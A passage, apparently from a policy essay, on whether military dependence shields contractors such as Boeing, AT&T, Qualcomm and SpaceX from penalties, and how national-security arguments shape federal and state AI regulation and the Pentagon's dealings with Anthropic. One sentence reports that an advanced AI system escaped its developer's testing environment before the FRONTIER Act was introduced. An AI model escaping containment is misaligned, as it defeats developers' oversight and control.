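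Congress can remove much of this discretion. A company convicted under the criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act, for example, automatically loses eligibility for contracts at the facility where the violation occurred, until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that it has corrected the problem. Congress still left an exception for a supplier the country badly needs. Only the president can grant it, by finding that the country's paramount interests require it and notifying Congress.

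An agency that keeps buying from a company during a scandal may find it legally harder to exclude that company later. Before awarding a contract, an agency has to find that the company is responsible. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2001 case in which the Department of Agriculture suspended Lion Raisins for falsifying certificates, after awarding it five contracts while aware of the evidence. A court ruled that the suspension was arbitrary. Some commentators have strongly criticized the decision, and courts have not followed it uniformly.

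### The record of the largest contractors

The most cited evidence that big contractors escape exclusion comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group. Its *Federal Contractor Misconduct* (2002) draws on public records from 1990 to 2002 on 43 of the government's top contractors. It counts 63 instances of misconduct or alleged misconduct at General Electric, which paid about $983 million in fines, settlements and similar costs; 63 at Lockheed Martin, which paid about $232 million; and 36 at Boeing, which paid about $358 million. The General Electric and Lockheed Martin totals include pollution cleanup.

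Courts had convicted 16 of the 43 companies of a total of 28 crimes. The government excluded only one company, General Electric, whose aircraft engine division it suspended for five days. The division had pleaded guilty to diverting millions of dollars of military aid.

The totals for individual companies are a poor measure of dishonesty because they mix convictions with unproven allegations, and because a company with dozens of subsidiaries has more opportunities to get into trouble. Comparing convictions with exclusions from contracting is more informative. In 1990, Northrop pleaded guilty to 34 counts of falsifying tests on a nuclear-armed cruise missile and on the Harrier aircraft. A federal prosecutor urged the Air Force to debar the company, but it paid a $17 million fine and remained eligible for contracts.

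POGO gives two explanations. Large companies can afford lawyers and the expensive compliance programs that administrative agreements require, and mergers have left the government with a single source for many weapons. Only the second explanation is about dependence. The suspension of Enron and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in March 2002 helps separate the two explanations, because both companies were large and could hire good lawyers, but no weapons program depended on them.

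The dependence explanation fits General Electric less well. The company's conviction concerned engines for the F-16 fighter. Pratt & Whitney also made engines for that aircraft, so the Air Force had an alternative for new engines, but the suspension still lasted less than a week. Perhaps the Air Force needed General Electric for parts and repairs on engines already in service, or perhaps the company negotiated well.

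General Electric also faced financial penalties but almost no exclusion from contracts. In 1990 the Pentagon set up a special office in Philadelphia to handle the company's violations. Over three years the office recovered $221.7 million, but apart from the five-day suspension, officials approved none of its recommendations for action against the company's corporate entities. The office concluded in its final report, quoted by POGO, that such action was probably "not a threatening remedy" for major contractors.

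### Boeing's suspension in 2003

In spring 2003, prosecutors were investigating whether Boeing had used stolen Lockheed documents to win Air Force rocket launches. Government Executive's *Large contractors tough to ban from federal business, watchdog says* quotes Seth Morris, a researcher at the Project On Government Oversight, as saying the government "has its hands tied" with the larger defense companies. Steven Shaw, the Air Force lawyer responsible for contractor conduct, disagreed, saying that the procedures made it no harder to exclude a large company and that agencies could keep buying from an excluded company if nobody else made the product.

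At first, events that summer supported Shaw. On July 24 the Air Force suspended three Boeing business units and three former employees. It also moved seven planned launches, worth roughly $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed, which had a comparable rocket. The suspension continued until March 2005.

But during those 20 months, the government granted Boeing three waivers for launch contracts together worth more than $100 million. Amey, in *Suspension and debarment*, writes that officials told POGO off the record that they had granted two of them because starting again with another supplier would have cost taxpayers money and taken years. Their reasoning is almost exactly the calculation in the inequality, although the account comes from unnamed officials through an organization that wanted stricter enforcement. Although the Air Force punished Boeing where Lockheed could take over the work,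 it still bought from Boeing where replacing it would have taken too long.

In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle criminal and civil charges, including charges over the stolen documents. The Air Force let it continue to compete for contracts, citing a "compelling national interest" (Fortune, 2024).

Lawyers who advise contractors draw a different lesson from the rules. A legal commentary on JD Supra lists "too big and/or too critical" to be suspended among contractors' common misconceptions. It argues, much as Shaw does, that an official can exclude an important company without cutting off anything the government truly needs, because current contracts can continue and agency heads can issue waivers. The commentary also warns that a settlement with prosecutors does not bind the officials who decide on debarment.

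This is correct as a statement of the law, and Boeing's 2003 suspension shows that it can happen in practice. But a waiver reduces the penalty along with the disruption. If the government waives exclusion for everything it cannot buy elsewhere, a company that sells only irreplaceable products loses very little. A company like Boeing, which also competes for work that others can do, has more to lose. A large company is therefore not immune, but it has a good deal of protection for any product that only it can supply.

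### The 737 MAX prosecution

Boeing's later criminal case involved passenger aircraft, but a conviction could have affected its military contracts. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration about the aircraft's flight-control software. They agreed the same day to defer prosecution if Boeing met conditions that included improving its compliance program.

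According to the Justice Department's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department found in May 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty. The plea left each agency to decide whether to bar Boeing from contracts. Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge means it now needs a Pentagon waiver* (2024) reported that the company was already discussing with the Pentagon how to preserve its government business.

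Few observers expected Boeing to lose that business. It was one of the military's five largest contractors, and the Pentagon had no other source for much of the work Boeing did, such as upgrades to its own aircraft. A commentator quoted by Legal Dive thought waivers on national security grounds were almost certain and supported granting them. Boeing's shares rose about 0.5 percent on the first trading day after the plea became public.

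The Pentagon never had to decide how to treat Boeing as a convicted company. In December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement, partly because it would have given Boeing a veto over the choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department, by then under the Trump administration, agreed to drop the charge.

Under the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), Boeing accepted a criminal penalty of $487.2 million, the legal maximum, but it had already paid half of that in 2021. It also agreed to pay $444.5 million to the victims' families and to spend at least $455 million on its compliance, quality and safety programs. Officials and news reports usually cite the total as $1.1 billion, but only $243.6 million of it was a new fine. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant of its choice instead of having an independent monitor.

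O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025, but he called the government's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive had signed a confession to every element of the crime (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He agreed with the objecting families that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but concluded that the law did not let him replace the prosecutors' judgment with his own.

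Some families appealed. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted and that the court lacked jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. It refused a rehearing in May 2026 and issued its final mandate on June 18.

The official record doesn't support the conclusion that the government dropped its case against Boeing to protect a defense supplier. The agreement lists the seriousness of the offense, Boeing's compliance reforms and compensation for the families among the considerations, but not Boeing's defense work. O'Connor doesn't discuss defense supply among the government's reasons either. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) did say that the dismissal allowed Boeing to avoid a conviction that could have jeopardized its position as a federal contractor.

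Prosecutors may have had unwritten reasons, particularly as the judge found one of their stated reasons so weak. But the military depended on Boeing about as much in July 2024, when the Justice Department was seeking a conviction, as it did in May 2025, when the department gave up on one. Dependence alone can't explain the change. The judge's rejection of the plea, the new administration's priorities and Boeing's reforms are all possible explanations.

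Agencies could also have debarred Boeing without a conviction. They can act on their own findings, and in the agreement Boeing admitted to facts that it acknowledged were a crime. But in March 2025, while the criminal charge was still pending, the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47. If dependence protected Boeing, this shows more in the Pentagon's purchasing than in the prosecutors' decisions.

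### AT&T's two antitrust cases

Outside the debarment system, the Pentagon has sometimes asked other parts of the government to spare a supplier. It did this twice for AT&T, the telephone monopoly, with different results.

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which also produced military equipment. That same year, at President Truman's request, AT&T took over management of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. During the Korean War the Pentagon asked for a delay in the case. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general, urging him to settle and warning that a breakup would disrupt defense work. A House antitrust subcommittee later found that Wilson's letter drew on text supplied by AT&T.

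The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric, but AT&T had to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications and license its existing patents, mostly without charge. Neither condition interfered with military supply. The Pentagon's intervention seems to have helped defeat the remedy that threatened defense work, the separation of Western Electric from AT&T, but it did not prevent other remedies.

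The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged it to drop the case, arguing that the military relied on a single integrated telephone network. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused, and President Reagan didn't overrule him. The trial was well advanced by then, and the judge had declined to dismiss the case. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

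The Pentagon did depend on its supplier in both cases, but in 1981 the official in charge was willing to resist the Pentagon. He could also break up AT&T while protecting much of what the military used. The settlement required the local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergency communications, and AT&T kept Western Electric, its long-distance network and most of Bell Labs.

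### Qualcomm in 2019

Qualcomm designs chips for mobile phones and owns many of the patents behind wireless standards. In May 2019, in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission, a federal judge ruled that Qualcomm's licensing practices violated antitrust law. She ordered the company to renegotiate licenses and to offer licenses to rival chipmakers. In July the Justice Department took the unusual step of opposing another federal agency and asked the appeals court to suspend the order while Qualcomm appealed. Officials from the Pentagon and the Department of Energy submitted statements saying that the order would endanger national security.

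Officials worried that the judge's order would lower Qualcomm's licensing income, which would reduce its research and weaken the US position against Chinese competitors in 5G, the newest generation of mobile networks. The order would not have stopped any chip deliveries, so their argument extended the idea of disruption from present supply to future investment. An official could make the same argument against almost any costly penalty, including a large fine.

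The appeals court suspended the main parts of the order in August 2019, noting the national security concerns but finding serious questions about the ruling's legal basis. A year later it reversed the ruling on antitrust grounds. The government's filings may have helped Qualcomm obtain the delay, but the company might well have won without them. The case suggests that defense officials will intervene against a penalty, but it is weaker evidence that their intervention decides the result.

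### SpaceX in 2025

During a public quarrel with Elon Musk in June 2025, President Trump suggested saving money by canceling government contracts with Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too vital to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel.

SpaceX launched many of the military's satellites, and its Dragon capsule was the only American spacecraft regularly carrying NASA astronauts to the space station. Boeing's competing capsule had returned from its first crewed flight in 2024 without its crew because of technical problems. Replacing SpaceX would have taken years, regardless of what officials thought of its owner.

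The SpaceX case is the clearest example of dependence protecting a supplier, because the usual alternatives, capture and political favor, can't easily explain why officials spared a company whose owner the president was attacking. But the account comes from a newspaper's unnamed sources, and Trump might have backed down for other reasons. The threat was also to cancel contracts over a personal dispute, so the episode shows little about whether a regulator would hesitate to fine SpaceX for breaking a rule.

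### What made the difference

Dependence protected these companies most when the proposed action would have interrupted something the military was using and could not soon replace, as with most of SpaceX's contracts and the launches for which Boeing received waivers. It gave Boeing less protection on launches that Lockheed could take over, and General Electric paid hundreds of millions of dollars while remaining a supplier.

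The outcome also depended on who made the decision. Agency heads who issue waivers are responsible for the programs that would suffer without a waiver, so they have a direct reason to be lenient. Baxter was not responsible for any weapons programs, and the Pentagon could only try to persuade him. It had more success persuading the attorney general in the 1950s, even though the company was similarly important to defense then.

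Officials also had more freedom when they could separate the part of a company they needed from the part they wanted to change. The telephone settlement of 1982 did this by keeping a central contact for emergencies, and debarment rules let an agency exclude only one division of a company. A company is harder to divide when its civilian and military work depends on the same product. This may be true of an AI lab if its government and commercial customers use versions of the same model.

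### Whether the labs are hard to replace

The most important condition, government dependence on the supplier, seems weak for any individual lab for now. The models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, all now cleared for classified networks, do many of the same tasks. The government excluded Anthropic in 2026 even though Claude was difficult to replace, which shows that officials were willing to accept some disruption.

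A military office that switches AI models may have to obtain security approval, rebuild and retest software around the new model, and retrain its staff. The switch could take many months even if the two models have nearly identical scores on public tests. The number of labs on a contract list therefore gives only a rough idea of how long it would take to replace a supplier.

Competition among labs also does less to protect the government from disruption when a rule affects every lab at once. If one company breaks a reporting rule, the Pentagon can replace it with another lab, but switching wouldn't help if a limit on releasing models kept all of them from delivering a new version. The disruption would then resemble the case in the one-supplier column of the invented example. Defense officials would therefore have a stronger reason to oppose such a limit than a fine on one lab.

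That disruption would not harm state regulators directly, but the Qualcomm case suggests how it could still affect them. If California sued a lab, the Pentagon could tell the court that the penalty would reduce the company's research and endanger national security. The judge could reject this argument. It would be more persuasive against an order to withdraw a model than against a penalty for a late report that the lab could pay from a few hours' revenue.

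The number of competing labs could also fall. In 2003 the Air Force could punish Boeing partly because Lockheed had a rocket of its own. In December 2006, with the Pentagon's support, the two companies combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The military then had no other American launch supplier for its largest satellites until SpaceX qualified to compete in 2015. If frontier labs merged or dropped out, the remaining ones would become harder to exclude, even if they gained no new support in Congress.

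## National security as an argument against AI regulation

A lab that employs few voters and has capable competitors can still argue that regulating it would help China. This national-security argument is much easier to make than the other two sources of protection are to build. A company can make it in a single letter, but it needs factories to win over members of Congress and years of military work to become hard to replace.

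### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of such arguments in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They called the process securitization. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares a threat to the survival of a state or something else people value. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures that people would reject in ordinary politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

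Buzan and his colleagues considered a speech about a mortal threat only an attempt at securitization, and the attempt fails if the audience is not persuaded. Their theory also leaves open whether the threat is real, so calling an argument securitization does not refute it.

In AI policy, some labs and government officials warn those who can pass or block a rule that China will take the lead. People normally use security arguments to give a government more power, but here they use them to ask legislators to give up a power they would otherwise use. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this framing makes lenient regulation look like the only patriotic choice.

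Lobbyists' statements about China are evidence that they tried to use national security to argue against regulation. To show that they succeeded, one needs evidence that a decision-maker abandoned a rule, and some reason to think that fear of China was the cause.

### Using the argument without a defense contract

Facebook, now Meta, had this argument ready in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes for Senate testimony. In the notes, which Abiri cites, he described US technology companies as a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook sold advertising, and no weapons program depended on it. The AI Now Institute dates the industry's use of the arms-race argument to the mid-2010s. Opponents used it against privacy and antitrust bills, which dealt with personal data and the treatment of smaller competitors, not military supply.

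The labs have used the argument just as broadly. In March 2025, before their prototype agreements with the Pentagon, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws, warning that they might undermine national security, and Google asked for federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. OpenAI also argued that national security required letting AI companies train on copyrighted work.

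According to the AI Now Institute, the industry's supporters once invoked the AI race mainly to block regulation, but now also use it to justify subsidies and direct investment.

Being a defense supplier may still make the national security argument more persuasive. Pentagon officials told a court that an antitrust order against Qualcomm would endanger national security, while a company with no military customers might have had to make that claim itself. But supplying the military and invoking national security do not guarantee protection, even together. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic even though the company had supplied it and warned about China.

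### The case for putting speed first

Supporters of the framing begin with AI's military value. A country with better models might find weaknesses in an enemy's networks sooner, sort intelligence faster and plan operations better. Abiri cites a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that such advantages would compound until rivals could not catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI would pose grave threats to US security within two to three years, but that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

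Rules could reduce the lead by making a lab wait for approval, shifting its engineers from research to compliance, or prompting researchers to leave for countries with fewer rules. State laws could multiply these effects. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an industry count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. State legislators also have little reason to consider the military consequences, because losing the lead would harm the whole country and only their own residents vote for them. Supporters of a single national standard, such as the R Street Institute in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, therefore see geopolitical as well as economic value in it.

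The argument also assumes that Congress can add a safety rule next year, but that the country might never regain a lead it has lost. If so, it makes sense to accept some risk now and regulate later from a position of strength.

Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if the lead would last, if rules would slow the labs enough to matter, and if getting ahead without safeguards would leave the country safer on balance. He rejects all three assumptions, but his evidence is stronger against some than others.

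### How long a lead lasts

Abiri's main evidence is how quickly Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from different models, the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment that year, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

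Abiri attributes the convergence to falling costs, openly published models, and researchers taking their knowledge to new jobs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training a model comparable to one of OpenAI's, while US competitors spent roughly $100 million, though he concedes that the model's full development cost was probably much higher.

These measures may understate the US lead. Chatbot Arena records users' preferences between answers, which are a poor guide to how well a model could attack a computer network. On a test like MMLU, gaps shrink as the best models approach the maximum score. Abiri's latest comparison is from February 2025, so it does not show how large the gap is now. Computing capacity may give an advantage that neither measure captures, since a military with ten times the capacity could run many more copies of an equally good model.

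A short lead is less valuable than a lasting one, as Abiri says, but a short delay can use up a larger share of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that US labs are six months ahead and a review delays every release by one month. The lead falls to five months and stays there, because each later model is late by the same month. A rule that slowed research itself by 5 percent would shrink the lead only slightly at first, but the loss would grow to 0.6 months after one year and 1.2 months after two. Whether a rule endangers the lead therefore depends on what kind of delay it causes, which makes the second assumption more important than the first.

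### How much safety rules slow the labs

Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months by 2022. Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent with a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision. Companies that completed testing there attracted 6.6 times as much investment as others.

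The drug figures show that an efficient regulator is faster than an inefficient one, but not that reviewing a drug is faster than not reviewing it. The companies that completed testing in Britain may have been better businesses to begin with, which would explain at least part of the extra investment. Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules can be costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened US bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised the industry's expenses by more than $50 billion a year.

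His evidence about China is more useful, because supporters of the framing often assume that Chinese companies work without restraint. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before public release. Baidu waited about six months for its chatbot's assessment. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once companies knew what documents to submit. The comparison weakens the claim that US rules would put only American labs at a disadvantage, but the six-month wait shows that requiring approval before release can cause serious delay.

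Most of the rules at issue in the United States are much lighter than a licensing system. For example, a lab can prepare the disclosures and incident reports that California's SB 53 requires while it trains its next model. Opponents often use the same warning about China against both kinds of rules, although the claim that rules slow the labs is plausible only for licensing and is weak for incident reports.

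### Whether racing makes a country safer

Abiri's last objection is that an unregulated race creates security threats of its own. He expects cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation first, followed by models that help small groups build biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Rivals would get the same dangerous capabilities soon after the leader did. If both countries dropped their safeguards to get ahead, neither would gain a lasting lead, and both would face the added danger. He calls this mutually assured deregulation.

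Supporters reasonably answer that if China will continue regardless, American restraint could leave the United States with the same dangers and a weaker position. This argument is strongest against rules whose benefits depend on China adopting them too, such as a worldwide limit on the most powerful models. It does not apply to rules that help the country that adopts them whatever others do. If a US lab has to report that its model broke into another company's systems, the US government learns about a threat at home, even if Chinese labs report nothing.

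Abiri makes a good case that not all regulation helps China, but he does not show that every safety rule improves security. In a close race, a burdensome rule with small benefits could still do more harm than good.

### Congress and preemption

The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws is the best test of how effective the national security argument is, because supporters of preemption argued openly that state laws would make the United States lose the AI race. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

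In the terms of securitization theory, the senators were an audience that accepted the threat from China but rejected the exceptional measure. At a hearing two months before the vote, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had said "we want to win against China", and the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had said much the same.

The margin probably overstates the opposition to preemption, since legislators often join the winning side once they know the result. The moratorium would also have affected state laws on many subjects besides frontier models, so a senator could vote against it to protect children from chatbots without having any view on incident reporting by AI labs.

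The attempt to use the NDAA later that year also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026), although one might expect a national security argument to be most persuasive in a defense bill that members dislike voting against. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* reports at least two failed attempts in Congress before the president acted alone.

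### What Trump did without Congress

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he declares that the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that US companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win.

Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and to withhold some of the money from a federal broadband program from states that had them. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to examine how federal standards might override state ones.

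Fear of China is less central to the order than its opening suggests, and a president who disliked regulation for ordinary economic reasons could have signed much the same order. Trump's specific complaints about state laws are that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, that some laws force "ideological bias" into models, and that some reach beyond state borders. The legal grounds he suggests for lawsuits concern interstate commerce, existing federal regulations and other unlawfulness, but not defense.

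His policy on chips raises a similar doubt. That same December, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI models, to approved customers in China. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, if the administration's main goal had been to preserve a narrow lead, it would have had at least as much reason to worry about those chips as about California's disclosure rules.

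In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, which the administration could not do itself. The framework's reasons are that development is "inherently interstate" and has "key foreign policy and national security implications". This is the administration's most direct use of national security as an argument against state regulation. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their control over where data centers go, and their rules for their own use of AI.

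The federal government conducts foreign policy and has the classified information, which is a respectable argument for leaving national security to it. But the White House also asked Congress not to create any new federal body to make rules for AI. If Congress had followed both recommendations, the states would have lost their power over AI development, and no new federal regulator would have taken their place.

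### Pressure on the states

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and by late November 2026 the administration had no statute that did so. The Federal Trade Commission had voted only to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

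The administration could still pressure legislators. Utah's HB 286, a Republican bill, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the legislation.

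The Utah letter shows that the White House had influence over legislators of its own party, whether or not fear of China moved them. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one while facing lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the industry's objections, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, months after Trump's order.

### The FRONTIER Act

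Congress returned to preemption in June 2026 with a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Its main authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have preempted state laws for three years, compared with ten in the earlier moratorium. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states still objected. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

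Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft's provisions on frontier models, and on July 23 they introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This preemption is narrow, but it covers the central subjects of the state safety laws.

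In exchange, the labs would face considerable federal control. They would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The government could restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The developer could seek a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify its order, and then go to court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the proposal "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", although he wanted changes.

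The labs' position weakened further after the November elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that replaced the ban on new state duties with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when labs use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

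Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may continue without him. She has not published the bill's full text, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office. The bill's final form is uncertain, but in about 18 months the leading proposals in Congress went from a ten-year ban on state AI rules to a federal minimum that states could exceed.

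### Why the president was easier to persuade

Supporters of the national security argument had the most success with Trump, who gave them an executive order, a task force and a legislative proposal. He could sue states and withhold money from them, but he could not preempt state law without Congress, which repeatedly declined to do so. The House voted for preemption once, as part of a budget bill with many other provisions, but it did not become law.

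This is partly because a president can act without assembling a majority, while members of Congress hear from governors, state legislators and parents' groups who want to keep state protections. Trump was also already hostile to AI regulation. He had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, so supporters of the national security argument did not have to change his mind.

The industry also uses arguments other than national security, and its largest claim for preemption in late 2026 was financial. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group behind the count of state bills, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take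 Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the association's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a December panel for consistent rules across the country and warned about the cost of conflicting rules to small businesses.

Fiefia, the Utah Republican, told the same panel that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His view suggests that preemption limited to frontier safety could win over some opponents of the 2025 moratorium. The effect would then depend largely on whether Congress replaced the state rules with strong federal ones, as Obernolte and Trahan proposed, or with very little, as the White House preferred.

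### National security as an argument for control

The belief that AI is vital to national security can also lead people to demand more regulation. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it just after an advanced AI system had escaped from its developer's testing environment. One of them, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the escape in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and argued that both innovation and guardrails were needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Cruz had used the same rivalry to argue for fewer rules.

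People who compare frontier labs to private nuclear facilities make a similar argument. Private companies own most US nuclear power plants, but they need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at the plants. Competition with China in nuclear technology has not persuaded Congress to let companies run reactors without a license. The comparison is imperfect because engineers understand how reactors fail much better than how frontier models fail. But it shows that the government can value an industry's strategic contribution and still consider it too dangerous to leave unregulated.

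The labs have supplied some of the material for this argument. In their 2025 submissions to the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI both urged closer cooperation with the government on security, including federal capacity to assess powerful models quickly. OpenAI wanted this cooperation to be voluntary, but an official who accepts the labs' account of the danger could just as easily conclude that assessments should be compulsory.

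Nvidia, which already faced export restrictions, may soon face tighter ones. In November 2026, after a counterintelligence scandal involving the company's chief executive, members of both parties pushed to restrict chip sales to China through the next NDAA. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions. Preemption of state law had failed to get into the previous year's bill. Congress had not enacted the chip restrictions by the start of December, but the two leaders' support suggests that national security is a more persuasive argument in Congress for controlling a technology company than for exempting one from state law.

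## The government's power over the labs it buys from

The main objection to the protection argument is that a large customer gains power over its supplier. A customer that buys most of a company's output can demand changes to the product, inspect the company's records and dictate the terms of sale. Lockheed sells mainly to governments and needs the US government's permission to export its fighters, so it has to accept much of what the Pentagon asks. If the labs come to depend on the military in a similar way, officials may find them easier to control.

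AI labs depend less on defense revenue than Lockheed does, so the Pentagon could do Anthropic little direct damage by buying elsewhere. But the government has legal powers that ordinary customers lack, and in early 2026 it used or threatened to use several of them against Anthropic within about a week.

### The powers

The government's simplest power is over contract terms. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every Pentagon contract for AI services to include a clause permitting "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). His memorandum set this condition for every lab that wanted to sell to the military, without a vote in Congress.

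A lab can refuse the condition and give up the sale, but officials may then exclude it from more than their own purchases. Besides suspending or debarring the lab, they can designate it a supply-chain risk, which means formally finding that it endangers government systems. That designation can also make other companies stop using the lab's products in their government work. National Law Review points out that contractors may not know whether the ban covers software that supports federal work only indirectly, such as an accounting tool, so some may remove the lab's products entirely.

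The government can also compel a company to supply it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give priority to orders for national defense. At one meeting, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both this law and a supply-chain-risk designation, although using the law would imply that the military needs Anthropic's model and the designation would imply that the model is too dangerous to use.

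Presidential control can also protect a contractor from other parts of the government. Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to coordinate their response with it, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. A lab under that instruction might obey the president more and be less open with Congress.

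### Anthropic's two restrictions

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed its two-year prototype agreement.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon agreed to these prohibitions by contract, but Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

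In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March.

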